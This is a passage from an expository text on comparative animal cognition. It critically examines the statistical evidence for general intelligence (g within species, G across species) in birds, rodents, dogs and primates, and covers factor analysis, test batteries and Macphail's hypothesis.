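Capability is the sum of the corrected scores, with each level treated as one unit wide. *M* is the sum of each score multiplied by the midpoint of its level, which is 0.5 for level 1, 1.5 for level 2 and so on. Suppose the capuchin solves every puzzle up to level 3 and none above. Its capability is 3, *M* is 4.5 and the spread is zero. The rat solves the mazes at all five levels but the other two puzzles only up to level 2, so its corrected scores are 1, 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Its capability is also 3, but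 *M* is 5.5 and the spread is √2 (about 1.41). The two animals have the same average score, but the spread shows that part of the rat's score comes from a particular skill at mazes.

Even a perfect score would not show that an animal had planned the whole sequence, because it could judge each choice as it came. To test for planning, the researchers could add a puzzle like a 1982 one that Tecwyn and colleagues describe, in which an orangutan had to choose between two keys. Each key opened a clear box containing another key, and only one of these second keys opened the box with the food. The orangutan chose the correct first key in 312 of 400 trials.

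Two puzzles that a random player is equally likely to solve may still differ in difficulty. If pilot animals of all four species found a lockbox with two choices harder than a maze with four, the researchers would have to place the lockbox levels higher on the scale before scoring any new animals.

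## Whether abilities correlate within a species

Researchers can also use a battery to test whether animals that do well on one task tend to do well on the others. They usually report the percentage of the differences between animals of one species that a single factor, g, accounts for. This percentage is easy to misread because it depends on the number of tasks and animals as well as on how closely the scores are related.

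### From scores to a single factor

Researchers first reverse scores such as errors and escape times, so that a higher number always means better performance. They then put the scores from every task on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks, so six tasks give 15 correlations. The table of these correlations is called the correlation matrix.

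Many animal studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of task scores that varies most between animals, called the first component. A task's loading is the correlation between its scores and this component. The average of the squared loadings is the share of the variance that the component explains.

*General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports a small study of 38 wild pied babblers, a southern African bird that lives in groups. The birds learned which of two lids hid a mealworm, relearned the task after the researchers swapped the lids' roles, and walked round a transparent barrier to reach another worm. The three tasks loaded on a single component at 0.82, 0.88 and 0.58. The researchers report that this component explained 59.5% of the variance, which is consistent with the average of the squared loadings, 0.59.

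A simple formula connects this share to the correlations. Suppose *k* tasks all correlate with one another at *r*, so that the first component gives them equal weight. The sum of the *k* scores has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. Dividing by *k*, which keeps the squared weights adding up to 1, leaves 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The total variance of the tasks is *k*, so:

share explained = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*

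If six tasks all correlate at 0.18, a single factor explains 1.9/6, or about 32%, of the variance in scores. That is close to the average of 34% that van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2019) give for the single factors in Burkart and colleagues' review of animal studies, in *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*. Yet at a correlation of 0.18, an animal's score on one task predicts only about 3% of the variance in another. An animal that is above average on the first task has roughly a 56% chance of being above average on the second.

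The number of tasks makes a large difference.

| Tasks | Share if all correlations are 0 | Share if all are 0.18 | Correlation needed for a share of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 45% | 0.10 |
| 6 | 17% | 32% | 0.28 |
| 12 | 8% | 25% | 0.35 |

A single factor explains about 40% of the variation in people's scores on intelligence tests, which typically have 11 to 17 measures. The same percentage from three tasks with birds would reflect much weaker correlations, because one factor tends to explain a larger share of the variation when there are fewer tasks.

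The share of variance explained also depends on the method. A principal component includes some of the variance peculiar to each task, such as measurement error, whereas factor analysis tries to exclude it. If six tasks all correlate at 0.18, the first component explains 32% of the variance, while a single factor fitted to the same data explains 18%.

### What unrelated tasks look like

Principal component analysis produces a first component even when tasks are unrelated. If the correlation *r* between tasks is zero, the formula puts that component's share of the variance at 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of tasks. The babblers' 59.5% should therefore be compared with 33%, the formula's value for three tasks.

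In a small sample, the first component of *k* unrelated tasks usually explains more than 1/*k* of the variance, because chance correlations are rarely exactly zero and the component is calculated to explain as much variance as possible. With two tasks, it explains (1 + |*r*|)/2 of the variance, where *r* is the correlation between them. A negative correlation raises this share as much as a positive one, because the component can subtract one score from the other instead of adding them. Among 20 animals, two unrelated tasks will correlate by chance at about 0.18 on average, ignoring sign, so the component will explain about 59% of the variance instead of 50%. With 200 animals, it will explain about 53%.

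Researchers can measure how large a factor chance alone would produce by separately shuffling each task's scores among the animals, which destroys any real relationship between the tasks, and repeating the analysis many times. In this procedure, called parallel analysis, they usually count a factor as real only if it is larger than 95% of the corresponding factors from the shuffled scores.

*Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* shows why the shuffling test is necessary. Thirty-one young pheasants completed nine tasks involving colours, locations, self-restraint and skill at getting food. The first factor explained 24% of the variance, more than double the 11% expected from 1/*k* for nine tasks, but it failed the shuffling test. The 36 correlations between tasks averaged about 0.03.

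The researchers then analysed every possible set of six of the nine tasks. Of the 84 sets, 14 passed the test, with factors that explained 29% to 36% of the variance. A team that had run only one of those 14 sets could have reported g in pheasants.

All 14 sets that passed included the same three tasks: pecking through paper to reach a worm, catching a worm that jerked about on a clock hand, and relearning the first pair of colours after a reversal. Of the 84 sets, 20 included all three tasks. Fourteen of those passed, and none of the other 64 did. Eight of the 14 also included a transparent barrier with a worm behind it. Birds that did well on the three tasks tended to do worse at the barrier, which does not fit an ability that helps with every task.

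### Results from mice, primates, dogs and pigeons

Laboratory mice have produced some of the most consistent results. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) summarises experiments in which Matzel and others tested mice on five learning tasks. Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and the first factor explained 38% to 43% of the variance. Mice that did well on the battery also tended to have better working memory. *A Modular Mind?* gives a wider range for mice, 23% to 44%.

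The mouse studies also have limitations. Most used males raised in standard laboratory conditions. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, add that most tasks in mouse batteries may depend on spatial ability, in which case the common factor could be spatial ability rather than general intelligence.

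Banerjee and colleagues ranked their 22 tamarins on each of 11 tasks and fitted a model in which every rank reflects a general factor plus influences specific to the task. The tasks' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.25, for grabbing a raisin that swung past the cage, to 0.54, for a task in which food appeared behind one barrier five times and then behind another. The mean squared loading was about 13%, so most of the variance was specific to the tasks. The model defines a loading as the square root of a share of variance, which can't be negative, so the fact that every loading was positive is not evidence for a general factor.

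A better test was to compare two tamarins on a task and see whether the one with the higher estimated general ability did better. It did in 64.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Random scores exceeded that figure in only 2.4% of 10,000 simulations, which supports a weak general factor. However, the tamarins were between 3 and 17 years old, and some had more experience of experiments than others, so part of the factor may reflect age or practice.

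Results for chimpanzees conflict. Van Horik and colleagues list great apes among the animals in which researchers have extracted a single factor. But Blackburn and colleagues describe a reanalysis in which Herrmann and others found two groups of abilities in chimpanzees, one for tracking where rewards were and another that combined quantities, causes and communication.

Some of this disagreement may come from how the data were analyzed. An unrotated factor analysis puts as much variance as possible on the first factor, while rotation spreads the variance over several factors to make each easier to interpret. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* warns that rotation can obscure a common factor. Chimpanzees could also have two groups of abilities that correlate with each other, in which case one factor and two factors would both describe the data.

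The evidence from dogs is mixed. In 2016, Arden and Adams found some evidence in border collies of a general factor, g, above more specific abilities, but they used only three tasks, one of them unreliable. *Age-related effects* describes a broader study of 129 dogs of many breeds. After the researchers dropped measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the rest, the remaining scores fell into two groups. One covered persistence with a food toy, getting food out of a box and remembering a hiding place, and the other covered two measures of learning from rewards. The groups correlated at 0.47. Older dogs did worse, but removing the effect of age lowered the correlation only to 0.43, so age was not the main reason for it.

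The researchers compared three models on repeat tests of 72 dogs. A model with g above the two groups fitted better than one with only g or one with two unrelated groups. This is limited evidence for g, because with only two groups, putting g above them is just another way of saying that they correlate. Researchers would need at least four groups to test whether one factor can account for all the correlations between them.

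Leaving out one task can change how abilities appear to correlate, as Flaim and Blaisdell found with 22 pigeons. The birds learned pairs of pictures, adapted to repeated colour reversals, remembered a colour for up to eight seconds and, in a test of reaction time, pecked a circle as soon as it lit up. Analysing all four tasks gave two components, which explained 36% and 32% of the variance, and reaction time loaded negatively on the first. Without reaction time, every measure loaded positively on the first component, which explained 44% or 45% of the variance, depending on the stage of training.

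Flaim and Blaisdell left reaction time out because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But learning the picture pairs still loaded only weakly, at 0.25 in one stage and 0.16 in the other. Two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory task. Only 15 birds completed every task. They differed greatly in age, and the older ones had usually taken part in more experiments. Flaim and Blaisdell interpret the result as evidence of a factor similar to g, but acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

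### How strong the correlations are on average

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020), Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues combined 555 correlations between cognitive abilities in animals. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they consider relatively weak support for general intelligence. If all the correlations in a six-task battery were equal and within that interval, the first component would explain between 24% and 41% of the variance. That covers much of the range that animal studies have reported as evidence for g.

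Poirier and colleagues object that component analysis, when misapplied, can produce spurious results and hide the causes of variation. For example, some genes might improve both memory and learning, while a harsh upbringing improves memory but slows learning. The two influences could cancel out, leaving no correlation between memory and learning for a component to summarise. The team analysed cognitive scores from related animals without reducing them to components, and found genetic associations that component analysis would have hidden.

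A low average correlation does not rule out a stronger relationship between the abilities themselves, because unreliable tests lower the observed correlation. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If each test has a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 will appear as 0.185.

*The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies of 25 species, distinguishes two kinds of reliability, consistency on the same task at different times and consistency across different tasks meant to measure the same ability. Consistency across tasks can be very poor. Van Horik and colleagues taught 111 pheasants to tell green from blue and later yellow from pink. The birds' learning speeds on these almost identical tasks correlated at only 0.06.

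Studies published since 2020 disagree. The babblers' component was large, but *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) reports no g in 143 wild mice from a South African semi-desert. The researchers measured attention, two kinds of problem-solving, learning, reversal learning and self-restraint. No two tasks correlated significantly, and the first component explained 20.4% of the variance, barely more than the 17% expected from six unrelated measures.

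The mouse tasks may have been too easy to reveal much. In one, the mice had to push open a door to escape from a box, and 122 of the 135 tested succeeded on their first three attempts, so the task barely separated one mouse from another. Many scores were also missing, since only 63 mice took the self-restraint test.

Solving the formula for *r* makes batteries of different sizes comparable. The last column of the following table gives the highest average correlation that each share allows, assuming the share refers to a first component. The true average may be lower, because uneven correlations produce a larger first component than equal ones with the same average.

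| Animals | Measures | Share if unrelated | Share reported | Highest possible average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australian magpies | 4 | 25% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Pied babblers | 3 | 33% | 60% | 0.39 |
| Rhesus monkeys | 6 | 17% | 48% | 0.38 |
| Laboratory mice | 5 | 20% | 38–43% | 0.29 |
| Pigeons, without reaction time | 4 | 25% | 44–45% | 0.27 |
| Pheasants, colour tasks only | 4 | 25% | 36% | 0.15 |
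| Striped mice | 6 | 17% | 20% | 0.04 |

(The magpie and rhesus monkey figures come from earlier studies that Blackburn and colleagues summarise.)

The two highest figures come from wild birds that took only three or four tasks. Neither battery included a social task, which Blackburn and colleagues note is typical of batteries for animals other than primates. A strong correlation among a few tests of learning and memory does not show whether birds that do well on them would also learn well from others.

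### Other reasons for scores to correlate

Associative learning is the most obvious alternative to general intelligence as an explanation for correlated abilities. Van Horik and colleagues tested how much this one process could explain by giving pheasants a battery of only colour tasks, in which the birds learned to choose one colour of each pair and then the other.

One factor passed the shuffling test and explained 36% of the variance, slightly more than the average for batteries that supposedly measure a wide range of abilities. Explaining that much variance is therefore not evidence that a factor is broad. Van Horik and colleagues propose calling their factor *a*, for associative learning, to distinguish it from *g*.

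The evidence for *a* is not very strong either. The 36% includes variance specific to each task, and averaging the squares of the factor's own loadings gives only about 18%. Only the two green-and-blue tasks had loadings above 0.4, the level the researchers regarded as important. If the birds differed in a general ability to learn associations, those that learned the first pair of colours faster should also have tended to learn the second faster, but the two speeds were hardly related.

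Scores can also correlate because tasks share incidental demands. The babblers' first two tasks used the same wooden block and lids on consecutive days, and scores on them correlated at 0.65. Scores on the barrier task correlated with these at only 0.14 and 0.29, neither statistically significant. The large first component therefore depends mostly on one pair of similar tasks. Researchers could test whether the ability is broader by replacing one of the pair with a different kind of problem and checking whether a large first component still appears.

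Motivation and boldness could raise an animal's scores on every task. If boldness were the only thing the tasks had in common, and it correlated with each of them at *b*, the tasks would correlate with one another at *b*². To produce Poirier and colleagues' average correlation of 0.185, boldness would have to correlate with each task at about 0.43. That is possible, but researchers who measure boldness should notice a correlation that strong.

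To check for explanations other than cognitive ability, the babbler researchers recorded how quickly each bird approached the task, how soon it came back for another trial, how much it weighed and how efficiently it foraged. None of these explained its general score. Mouse researchers can reduce the risk that hunger affects every score by varying the incentive. Some of their tasks require a mouse to escape from water or avoid something unpleasant, and hunger can't explain good performance on those. The pigeons did every task in the same touch-screen box for the same grain, so a hungrier bird might have done better on all of them.

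Dogs that were more active in an unfamiliar room had higher general scores, with a coefficient of 0.47. Squaring this gives 22%, so activity could account for at most about a fifth of the differences in the general factor. *Age-related effects* counts the link as evidence for g, because exploration goes with better performance in many species. But the same link would appear if lively dogs simply try harder. Burkart and colleagues describe a more informative experiment, which changed exploration directly by giving mice a drug. The mice explored more, but their scores did not improve.

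Researchers can't fully check for motivation in animals that refuse to take part. Only 31 of 200 pheasants completed all nine tasks. If the missing birds were mostly timid or slow, the remaining ones may have been too alike for a general factor to show up. Selecting willing birds could also create correlations that don't exist in the whole flock, if willingness depends on several traits.

### What would validate g

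A general factor is more credible if it predicts something that researchers did not use to calculate it. An average of about two weeks after the main battery, 59 of the dogs learned which side of the experimenter had a plate with food, and then learned the reverse. Dogs with higher general scores needed fewer trials at both stages, with moderate correlations of −0.42 and −0.34. A similar test with a reward other than food would help rule out appetite as the explanation.

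The general score should also be stable over time. When the researchers repeated the battery within six months, the reliability of the dogs' scores was 0.91. It was still 0.87 for dogs retested after two to two and a half years, but only 0.28 for the 22 retested after a longer interval. Among the 18 babblers that took the battery twice, the repeatability of the general score was 0.50. The factor therefore seems to reflect more than an animal's mood on the day, at least in these two species, although a stable temperament would also produce stable scores.

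In people, g predicts health and lifespan. Rochais and colleagues looked for a similar link by recording which striped mice survived the dry season, when food is scarce. The mice's scores on the first component did not predict survival, but their scores on some of the individual tasks did. Mice that were better at escaping from the box or getting round a transparent barrier survived longer, as did males that were better at reversal learning. Mice that were better at pulling lids off food wells died sooner.

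The escape box and the food wells were both supposed to measure problem-solving, yet they predicted survival in opposite directions. Rochais and colleagues suggest that the mice that opened more lids may have been bolder or keener on food, and that such mice take more risks. The links to survival are also fragile. The escape-box link depends on the 13 mice that did not succeed straight away, and the barrier link depends on 31 mice. The main survival analysis tested 24 possible effects and found four significant, all with *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.05, when about one would be expected by chance.

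Babblers with higher general scores produced fewer young. In 90 breeding records from 19 dominant birds, an increase of one standard deviation in the score went with about 16% fewer fledglings a year. The researchers suggest a trade-off, since maintaining a brain and raising young both take energy. Age may also be involved, because older females had lower scores and tended to produce more fledglings. The general score did not predict how many young survived to independence, which depended mainly on drought.

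Results from other birds differ. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* cites research that linked better cognitive performance to reproductive success in Western Australian magpies. It also cites a study of pheasants in which birds better at reversal learning were less likely to survive in the wild.

A negative link with survival or reproduction does not count against g, because a real ability can do more harm than good in a particular environment. A positive link would not confirm that the factor is intelligence either, since health or boldness could improve both test scores and survival. The general score would have to predict the outcome better than the individual tasks do, and still do so after researchers had allowed for age, health and temperament. In striped mice, the general score did not predict the outcome better than individual tasks did, and the babbler study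 did not make this comparison.

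## Comparing species on the same tests

Researchers need many animals of one species to study g, but many species to study G, because each species contributes only one average per task no matter how many of its animals they test. Finding G therefore provides little evidence about whether g exists within any of those species.

### Surveys of published results

Deaner and colleagues published the best-known evidence for G in 2006. They gathered laboratory results for 24 primate genera (groups of closely related species) on nine kinds of task, including detours, reversal learning and tool use. One factor accounted for about 85% of the variance, and the great apes outperformed all other genera. Burkart and colleagues describe the 85% as the share of species rankings that the factor predicted correctly, and warn against comparing it directly with percentages from principal component analysis.

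In 2011, Reader and others compared 62 primate species using a different kind of evidence, published reports of animals inventing new behaviours, learning from others, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another. One factor explained over 65% of the variance in these five measures. If that factor was the first principal component, the average correlation between the measures was at most about 0.56, roughly three times the average of 0.185 that Poirier and colleagues found between individual animals' abilities.

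Species that did well on Reader's factor also tended to do well on Deaner's, and both factors correlated with brain size. This agreement is the best argument for G, because the quirks of laboratory tests should not affect reports of what animals did of their own accord. But the agreement is also compatible with a mind of separate skills. *A Modular Mind?* points out that several skills could have evolved together because the same way of life favoured them all. Group living, for example, might favour both social coordination and reasoning by analogy. Species averages for the two would then correlate even if the skills had nothing else in common.

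### How averages can exaggerate G

Averaging scores within each species removes much of the noise in individual scores, which makes correlations between tasks look stronger. Suppose differences between species in a general ability contribute a variance of 1 to scores on every task, while mood, luck and other influences that are unrelated from one task to the next add a variance of 4 to individual scores. Across individual animals pooled from all the species, two tasks correlate at 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging 16 animals per species first reduces the unrelated variance to 4/16, or 0.25, and raises the correlation to 1/1.25, or 0.8.

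An average describes a species better than one animal can, so the second figure isn't wrong. In a memory test with marmosets and squirrel monkeys, each species' average followed the usual forgetting curve, although several individuals' scores did not. But the fact that the second figure is higher is not evidence that G is a stronger influence than g.

Differences between laboratories can create a spurious G, making one species seem more intelligent in general than another. If the laboratory that tests capuchins gives them weeks of practice and the one that tests lemurs gives them an afternoon, the capuchins will do better on every task, even if the two species are equally able. It is hard to tell from published averages whether a difference in scores comes from the species or from the laboratories that tested them.

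Missing data can also hide exceptions. A species that is unusually good at one kind of problem may look uniformly average if researchers have tested it only on other kinds.

### Seven species on seventeen tasks

*A Modular Mind?* (Federica Amici and others, 2012) analysed individual results from 99 primates that had taken similar tests: 19 chimpanzees, 5 bonobos, 10 orangutans, 8 gorillas, 18 spider monkeys, 27 brown capuchins and 12 long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks covered four domains. In memory tasks, the animals had to find food under one of three cups after 30 seconds or 30 minutes. In transposition tasks, they had to keep track of the food while the cups changed places. In support tasks, they had to pull the cloth or string that would bring the food with it. In inhibition tasks, they had to hold back an obvious but wrong response.

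The researchers' preferred model divides performance into three parts:

performance = the species' general level + its particular strength or weakness in the domain + everything else

The first two parts each explained 17% of the variance, and the second makes the result harder to reconcile with G. Of all the species, spider monkeys did best at support tasks and orangutans did best at inhibition. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall.

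The 17% is closer to Deaner's 85% than it looks. Error made up 66% of the variance, including chance differences between trials, which an analysis of averages mostly removes. General level accounted for half of the 34% that the model explained.

Amici and colleagues also tested whether the use of species averages had hidden domain-specific differences in earlier studies. They repeated their analysis using only the rankings of the species' averages. General level then explained 24% of the variance and domain-specific strengths 32%, so those strengths were still clear. The use of individual data therefore can't by itself explain why the two studies disagree.

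The choice of species may explain more of the disagreement. All seven species come from groups that did well in Deaner's comparison. Suppose general ability has a variance of 4 across a wide range of primates, and strengths in particular domains add a variance of 1. General ability then accounts for 80% of the differences between species. In a narrower sample, where general ability has a variance of only 1 and the domain strengths still add 1, its share falls to 50%. Both studies could therefore be right about the species they compared. Amici and colleagues doubt this explanation and argue that using similar species could equally have made a general factor easier to find.

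The tasks also differed. Deaner's survey included tests of tool use and of learning to tell objects apart, which great apes do well on, but almost nothing on inhibition. Amici and colleagues chose simpler tasks and had results for every species in every domain, which made exceptions easier to detect.

Differences between experimenters could also have affected their results, because four of the six experimenters collected data in only one domain. One person tested all three monkey species, however, and when the researchers analysed only those species, domain-specific strengths still explained 13% of the variance. This makes it less likely that the experimenters caused the effect, although the ape results remain open to doubt.

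Differences between individuals of the same species explained less than 4% of the variance. This is weak evidence against g, because most tasks had six trials or fewer, too few to measure one animal's ability well. In *Where is the evidence for general intelligence in nonhuman animals?*, Huber (2017) doubts both g and G, arguing that rigorous tests suited to each species have not yet supported either.

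### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving every species the same battery. The most widely used is the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Herrmann and others introduced in 2007. Its 16 tasks cover physical cognition (space, quantities and causality) and social cognition (social learning, communication and theory of mind). Herrmann's team tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half.

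The children and chimpanzees did equally well in the physical domain, and both did better than the orangutans. The children did better than both ape species in the social domain. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people do not simply have more of a general ability than apes. They proposed that young children already have special social skills for learning from the people around them.

The results on the physical tests make it hard to attribute the children's advantage to general ability alone, but they don't show that the social advantage is inborn. The children had grown up among people and the demonstrators were human, so Leavens and colleagues' criticism about unequal upbringing applies here. The division into physical and social domains is also doubtful. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis of the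 chimpanzees' and children's scores that found a separate group of spatial abilities but no clear division between physical and social ones.

According to Schubiger and colleagues, researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten other primate species. Two of them, olive baboons and long-tailed macaques, did about as well as the apes on most of it. Chimpanzees were better only at spatial problems and tool use. If G rises with brain size, monkeys should have done worse than apes on more of the tasks, unless the tasks were too easy or too noisy to show the difference.

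### Ravens and parrots

Pika and colleagues adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens. The birds took the tests at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months of age, choosing by pointing or pecking with their beaks. One dropped out during the second round. The researchers compared the birds with the chimpanzees and orangutans from the 2007 study.

| Part of the battery | Example | Ravens compared with the apes |
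|---|---|---|
| Space | Finding food after cups change places | Worse |
| Quantities | Choosing the larger of two amounts | Similar |
| Causality | Choosing the cup that rattles | Slightly worse |
| Social learning | Opening a device after a demonstration | No clear difference |
| Communication | Choosing the cup a person points to | Slightly worse |
| Theory of mind | Choosing the cup a person is trying to reach | Similar |

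(The labels are ambitious. Pika and colleagues note that following someone's gaze, which the battery counts under theory of mind, is at most a step towards it.)

Chimpanzees did much better than ravens on spatial tasks. In the researchers' model, a chimpanzee's odds of a correct choice were about 4.5 times a raven's, so where a raven chose correctly half the time, a chimpanzee would do so about 82% of the time.

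The similarities are less certain. In causal tasks, a chimpanzee's estimated odds of success were about 1.5 times a raven's, but the confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.5, so the ravens may have done as well as the chimpanzees or considerably worse. The test of whether the gap between species varied across the parts of the battery gave a *p*-value of 0.059. Pika and colleagues call this significant, although it is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

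The ravens did about as well at 4 months as at 16, which the researchers interpret as a sign of rapid development. But one experimenter ran most of the first two rounds and another ran most of the last two. The effect of the experimenter varied noticeably between birds and tasks, so the change could have hidden some improvement with age.

Pika and colleagues doubt that a primate battery is suitable for ravens. Its tasks reflect the daily problems of people and great apes, such as finding food and using tools, whereas ravens hide meat in many scattered places and don't habitually use tools. The ravens' poor spatial scores are particularly suspicious because ravens depend on remembering where they hid their food. The researchers suggest that the ravens may have seen the experimenter as a competitor for the food. They also note that human demonstrators may be poor substitutes for other ravens.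 In an earlier study, young ravens began to follow another raven's gaze at about eight weeks old, but didn't follow a person's until seven weeks later.

Results from parrots support these doubts. In another study, four parrot species performed at chance level on all the battery's physical and social scales, although parrots have done well in many other experiments. The people who tested the ravens had also raised them by hand, which was not true of the parrots. Nobody has shown that this is why the parrots scored so far below the ravens, but the battery may be measuring familiarity with the testers as well as intelligence.

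### Self-control in 36 species

In a larger comparison published in 2014, MacLean and others used only two tasks to find out which species were best at holding back an unhelpful response. They tested 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates and other mammals.

In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food under the same cup. On the last trial, it watches the researcher move the food to another cup, and it fails if it returns to the old one. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researcher then switches to a transparent tube, and the animal passes if it still goes to the open end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the side.

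Great apes were among the best performers on the tests. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted success better than any other measure. Species with more varied diets also tended to do better, but social group size was not a strong predictor.

Results from birds soon complicated the link between brain size and success. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws did as well as great apes in the cylinder task, despite having far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that great tits succeeded in 80% of trials, close to the results for apes and crows, although a chimpanzee's brain is several hundred times larger than a great tit's. Absolute brain size may still predict success among close relatives, but it is a poor predictor across birds and mammals.

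Results from parrots raise doubts about what the cylinder task measures. Great apes, crows and parrots will all wait longer than most other animals for a larger reward. Yet in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, four parrot species did markedly worse than crows in the cylinder task, then improved with practice. An animal that improves over a few trials may be learning that a transparent wall is solid. Amici and colleagues found a further hint that transparent barriers affect results. Their model fitted better when they separated the two inhibition tasks with transparent barriers from the other three, but they split up the memory tasks at the same time, which may also have improved the fit.

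The word "self-control" may also overstate what these tests measure. An animal waiting for a larger reward chooses between two outcomes, while one getting food out of a cylinder only has to stop a useless movement. *The comparative science of "self-control"* praises the size of the 2014 study but argues that the study's conclusion offers no insight into how self-control evolved.

In a separate reanalysis of the A-not-B results, *Self-control has a social role in primates* compares each group of species with the 33% success expected from choosing among three cups at random. Only monkeys and apes did better than that, which the study takes as evidence that no other animals have this kind of self-control. That conclusion is too strong for birds, because the test included only three bird species, and an average over three species has to be well above chance to be significant. Chance is also a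 strange standard for this task, because an animal with no self-control should go back to the old cup every time and score zero. A score of 33% could therefore mean that some animals held back.

### Two mouse lemurs from the same forest

Comparing close relatives that live in the same place removes many differences that could affect the results. In *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (2021), Henke-von der Malsburg, Kappeler and Fichtel studied two species that forage alone at night in Kirindy Forest, Madagascar. Grey mouse lemurs eat a wide range of foods and live in many kinds of forest. Madame Berthe's mouse lemur has a much narrower diet and lives only in a small area of dry forest.

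The researchers caught 120 grey mouse lemurs and 34 of the smaller species, usually kept each animal for up to three nights, and released it where they had found it. They ran 1,104 tests, including ten cognitive tasks and two personality tests.

Grey mouse lemurs and Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs differed on 13 of 21 measures, and each species did better on six. Grey mouse lemurs opened more food wells, persisted longer with blocked lids, made fewer errors in a maze and adjusted better when the rewarded location changed. Madame Berthe's mouse lemurs were faster to learn which pattern marked the food and to relearn it after a reversal.

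Henke-von der Malsburg and colleagues think a varied way of life favours innovation and flexible use of space, while a specialist in a stable environment benefits more from quickly learning what predicts food. The results fit this explanation, but a comparison of two species can't establish it. The lemurs also differ in size and evolutionary history, and the grey mouse lemurs' persistence could explain some of their success at opening wells.

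The two species did about equally well in the cylinder task and in two tasks that involved pulling food within reach. These results are weak evidence that the species have equal abilities, because the scores were noisy enough to hide a real difference. When animals repeated the cylinder task, their error scores had a repeatability of only 0.14, and the measures from repeated string-pulling were no more consistent.

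The researchers found neither g nor G. They tested for G by pooling individual animals from both species, because two species are too few for a meaningful correlation between averages. If the two averages differ on both of any two tasks, those tasks correlate perfectly, either positively or negatively. The finding therefore doesn't directly contradict Deaner's, but it does show that the generalist species was not simply better at everything.

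A collaboration called ManyPrimates has shown how to collect such data for many more species. Its members at zoos, sanctuaries and research centres used the same procedure to test short-term memory in 421 primates from 41 species. The animals watched a person hide food under a cup and had to choose the right cup after a delay. In the results, published in 2022, apes did best, followed by African and Asian monkeys. American monkeys scored lower, as did lemurs and their relatives. Closely related species had similar scores, but they also tend to live in similar ways, so the researchers could not fully separate the effects of ancestry from those of diet or social life. One task isn't enough to detect G, but several tasks run this way would avoid many of the problems with published averages.

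### Macphail's hypothesis

Euan Macphail would have looked for a contextual variable behind each of these differences. In 1985, he concluded that there were "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates" other than humans. A qualitative difference means that one species has a mental mechanism another lacks, while a quantitative one means that both have it but it works better in one.

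Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, defend half of this claim. They argue that nonhuman vertebrates differ quantitatively but not qualitatively. Their main evidence comes from tasks on which monkeys once seemed to show an ability that pigeons lacked.

In one of these tasks, an animal sees a sample picture and has to choose which of two others matches it. It could learn the general rule "choose the match", or memorise the correct response to each display. Monkeys trained with two pictures often applied the rule to new ones, but pigeons usually failed to.

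Two changes helped the pigeons in later experiments. They had to peck the sample 20 times before the other pictures appeared, which presumably made them treat it as separate from the choices, and they were trained with three pictures instead of two. Two pictures produce only four displays, because either can be the sample and the match can be on the left or right. Three pictures produce 12 (3 samples × 2 wrong choices × 2 positions), which are harder to memorise. With both changes, the pigeons matched new pictures about as well as the monkeys. Both species succeeded when the new pictures were a colour and a shape but failed when they were two shapes, and the shared failure is better evidence of a similar process than the shared success.

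Pigeons and monkeys can also learn to touch five pictures in a fixed order, A to E. When researchers then showed two of the pictures at a time, monkeys touched them in the right order. Pigeons did so only if the pair included A or E, as if they had learned the ends of the list but not the middle. Colombo and Scarf suspected that the sudden change of task had confused the birds. They taught four pigeons a four-picture list and mixed four trials of the middle pair, B and C, into each session of 36 ordinary trials. All four birds did well.

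This removes the evidence that pigeons don't know the middle of the list, but they may still remember the list differently from monkeys. The later the first picture of a pair came in the list, the longer monkeys took to find it, as though they were running through the list from the start. Pigeons showed no such delay in the earlier tests, and their higher accuracy in the new ones doesn't explain why.

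Species can also get matching scores because a test isn't sensitive enough to tell them apart. Suppose an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then has to choose between B and D for the first time. Chimpanzees, monkeys, rats and pigeons all tend to choose B, which could mean that they inferred the order. Colombo and Scarf describe a simpler explanation. If the animal treats the new pair as B and C, as C and D, or as an unknown pair, each a third of the time, it will choose B every time in the first two cases and half the time in the third. That gives (1 + 1 + 1/2)/3, or 83%, which is close to the real results, so all four species could reach that score and still differ greatly in how well they reason.

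The primate comparisons are harder for Macphail to explain. A contextual variable such as hunger or fear might make one species worse at everything, but it would not make spider monkeys best at support tasks and orangutans best at inhibition. Nor would it easily explain why different mouse lemurs did better on different tasks. Macphail would need a separate contextual variable for each reversal. Such variables may exist, as the transparent cylinder shows, but someone has to identify them and test whether removing them makes the difference disappear.

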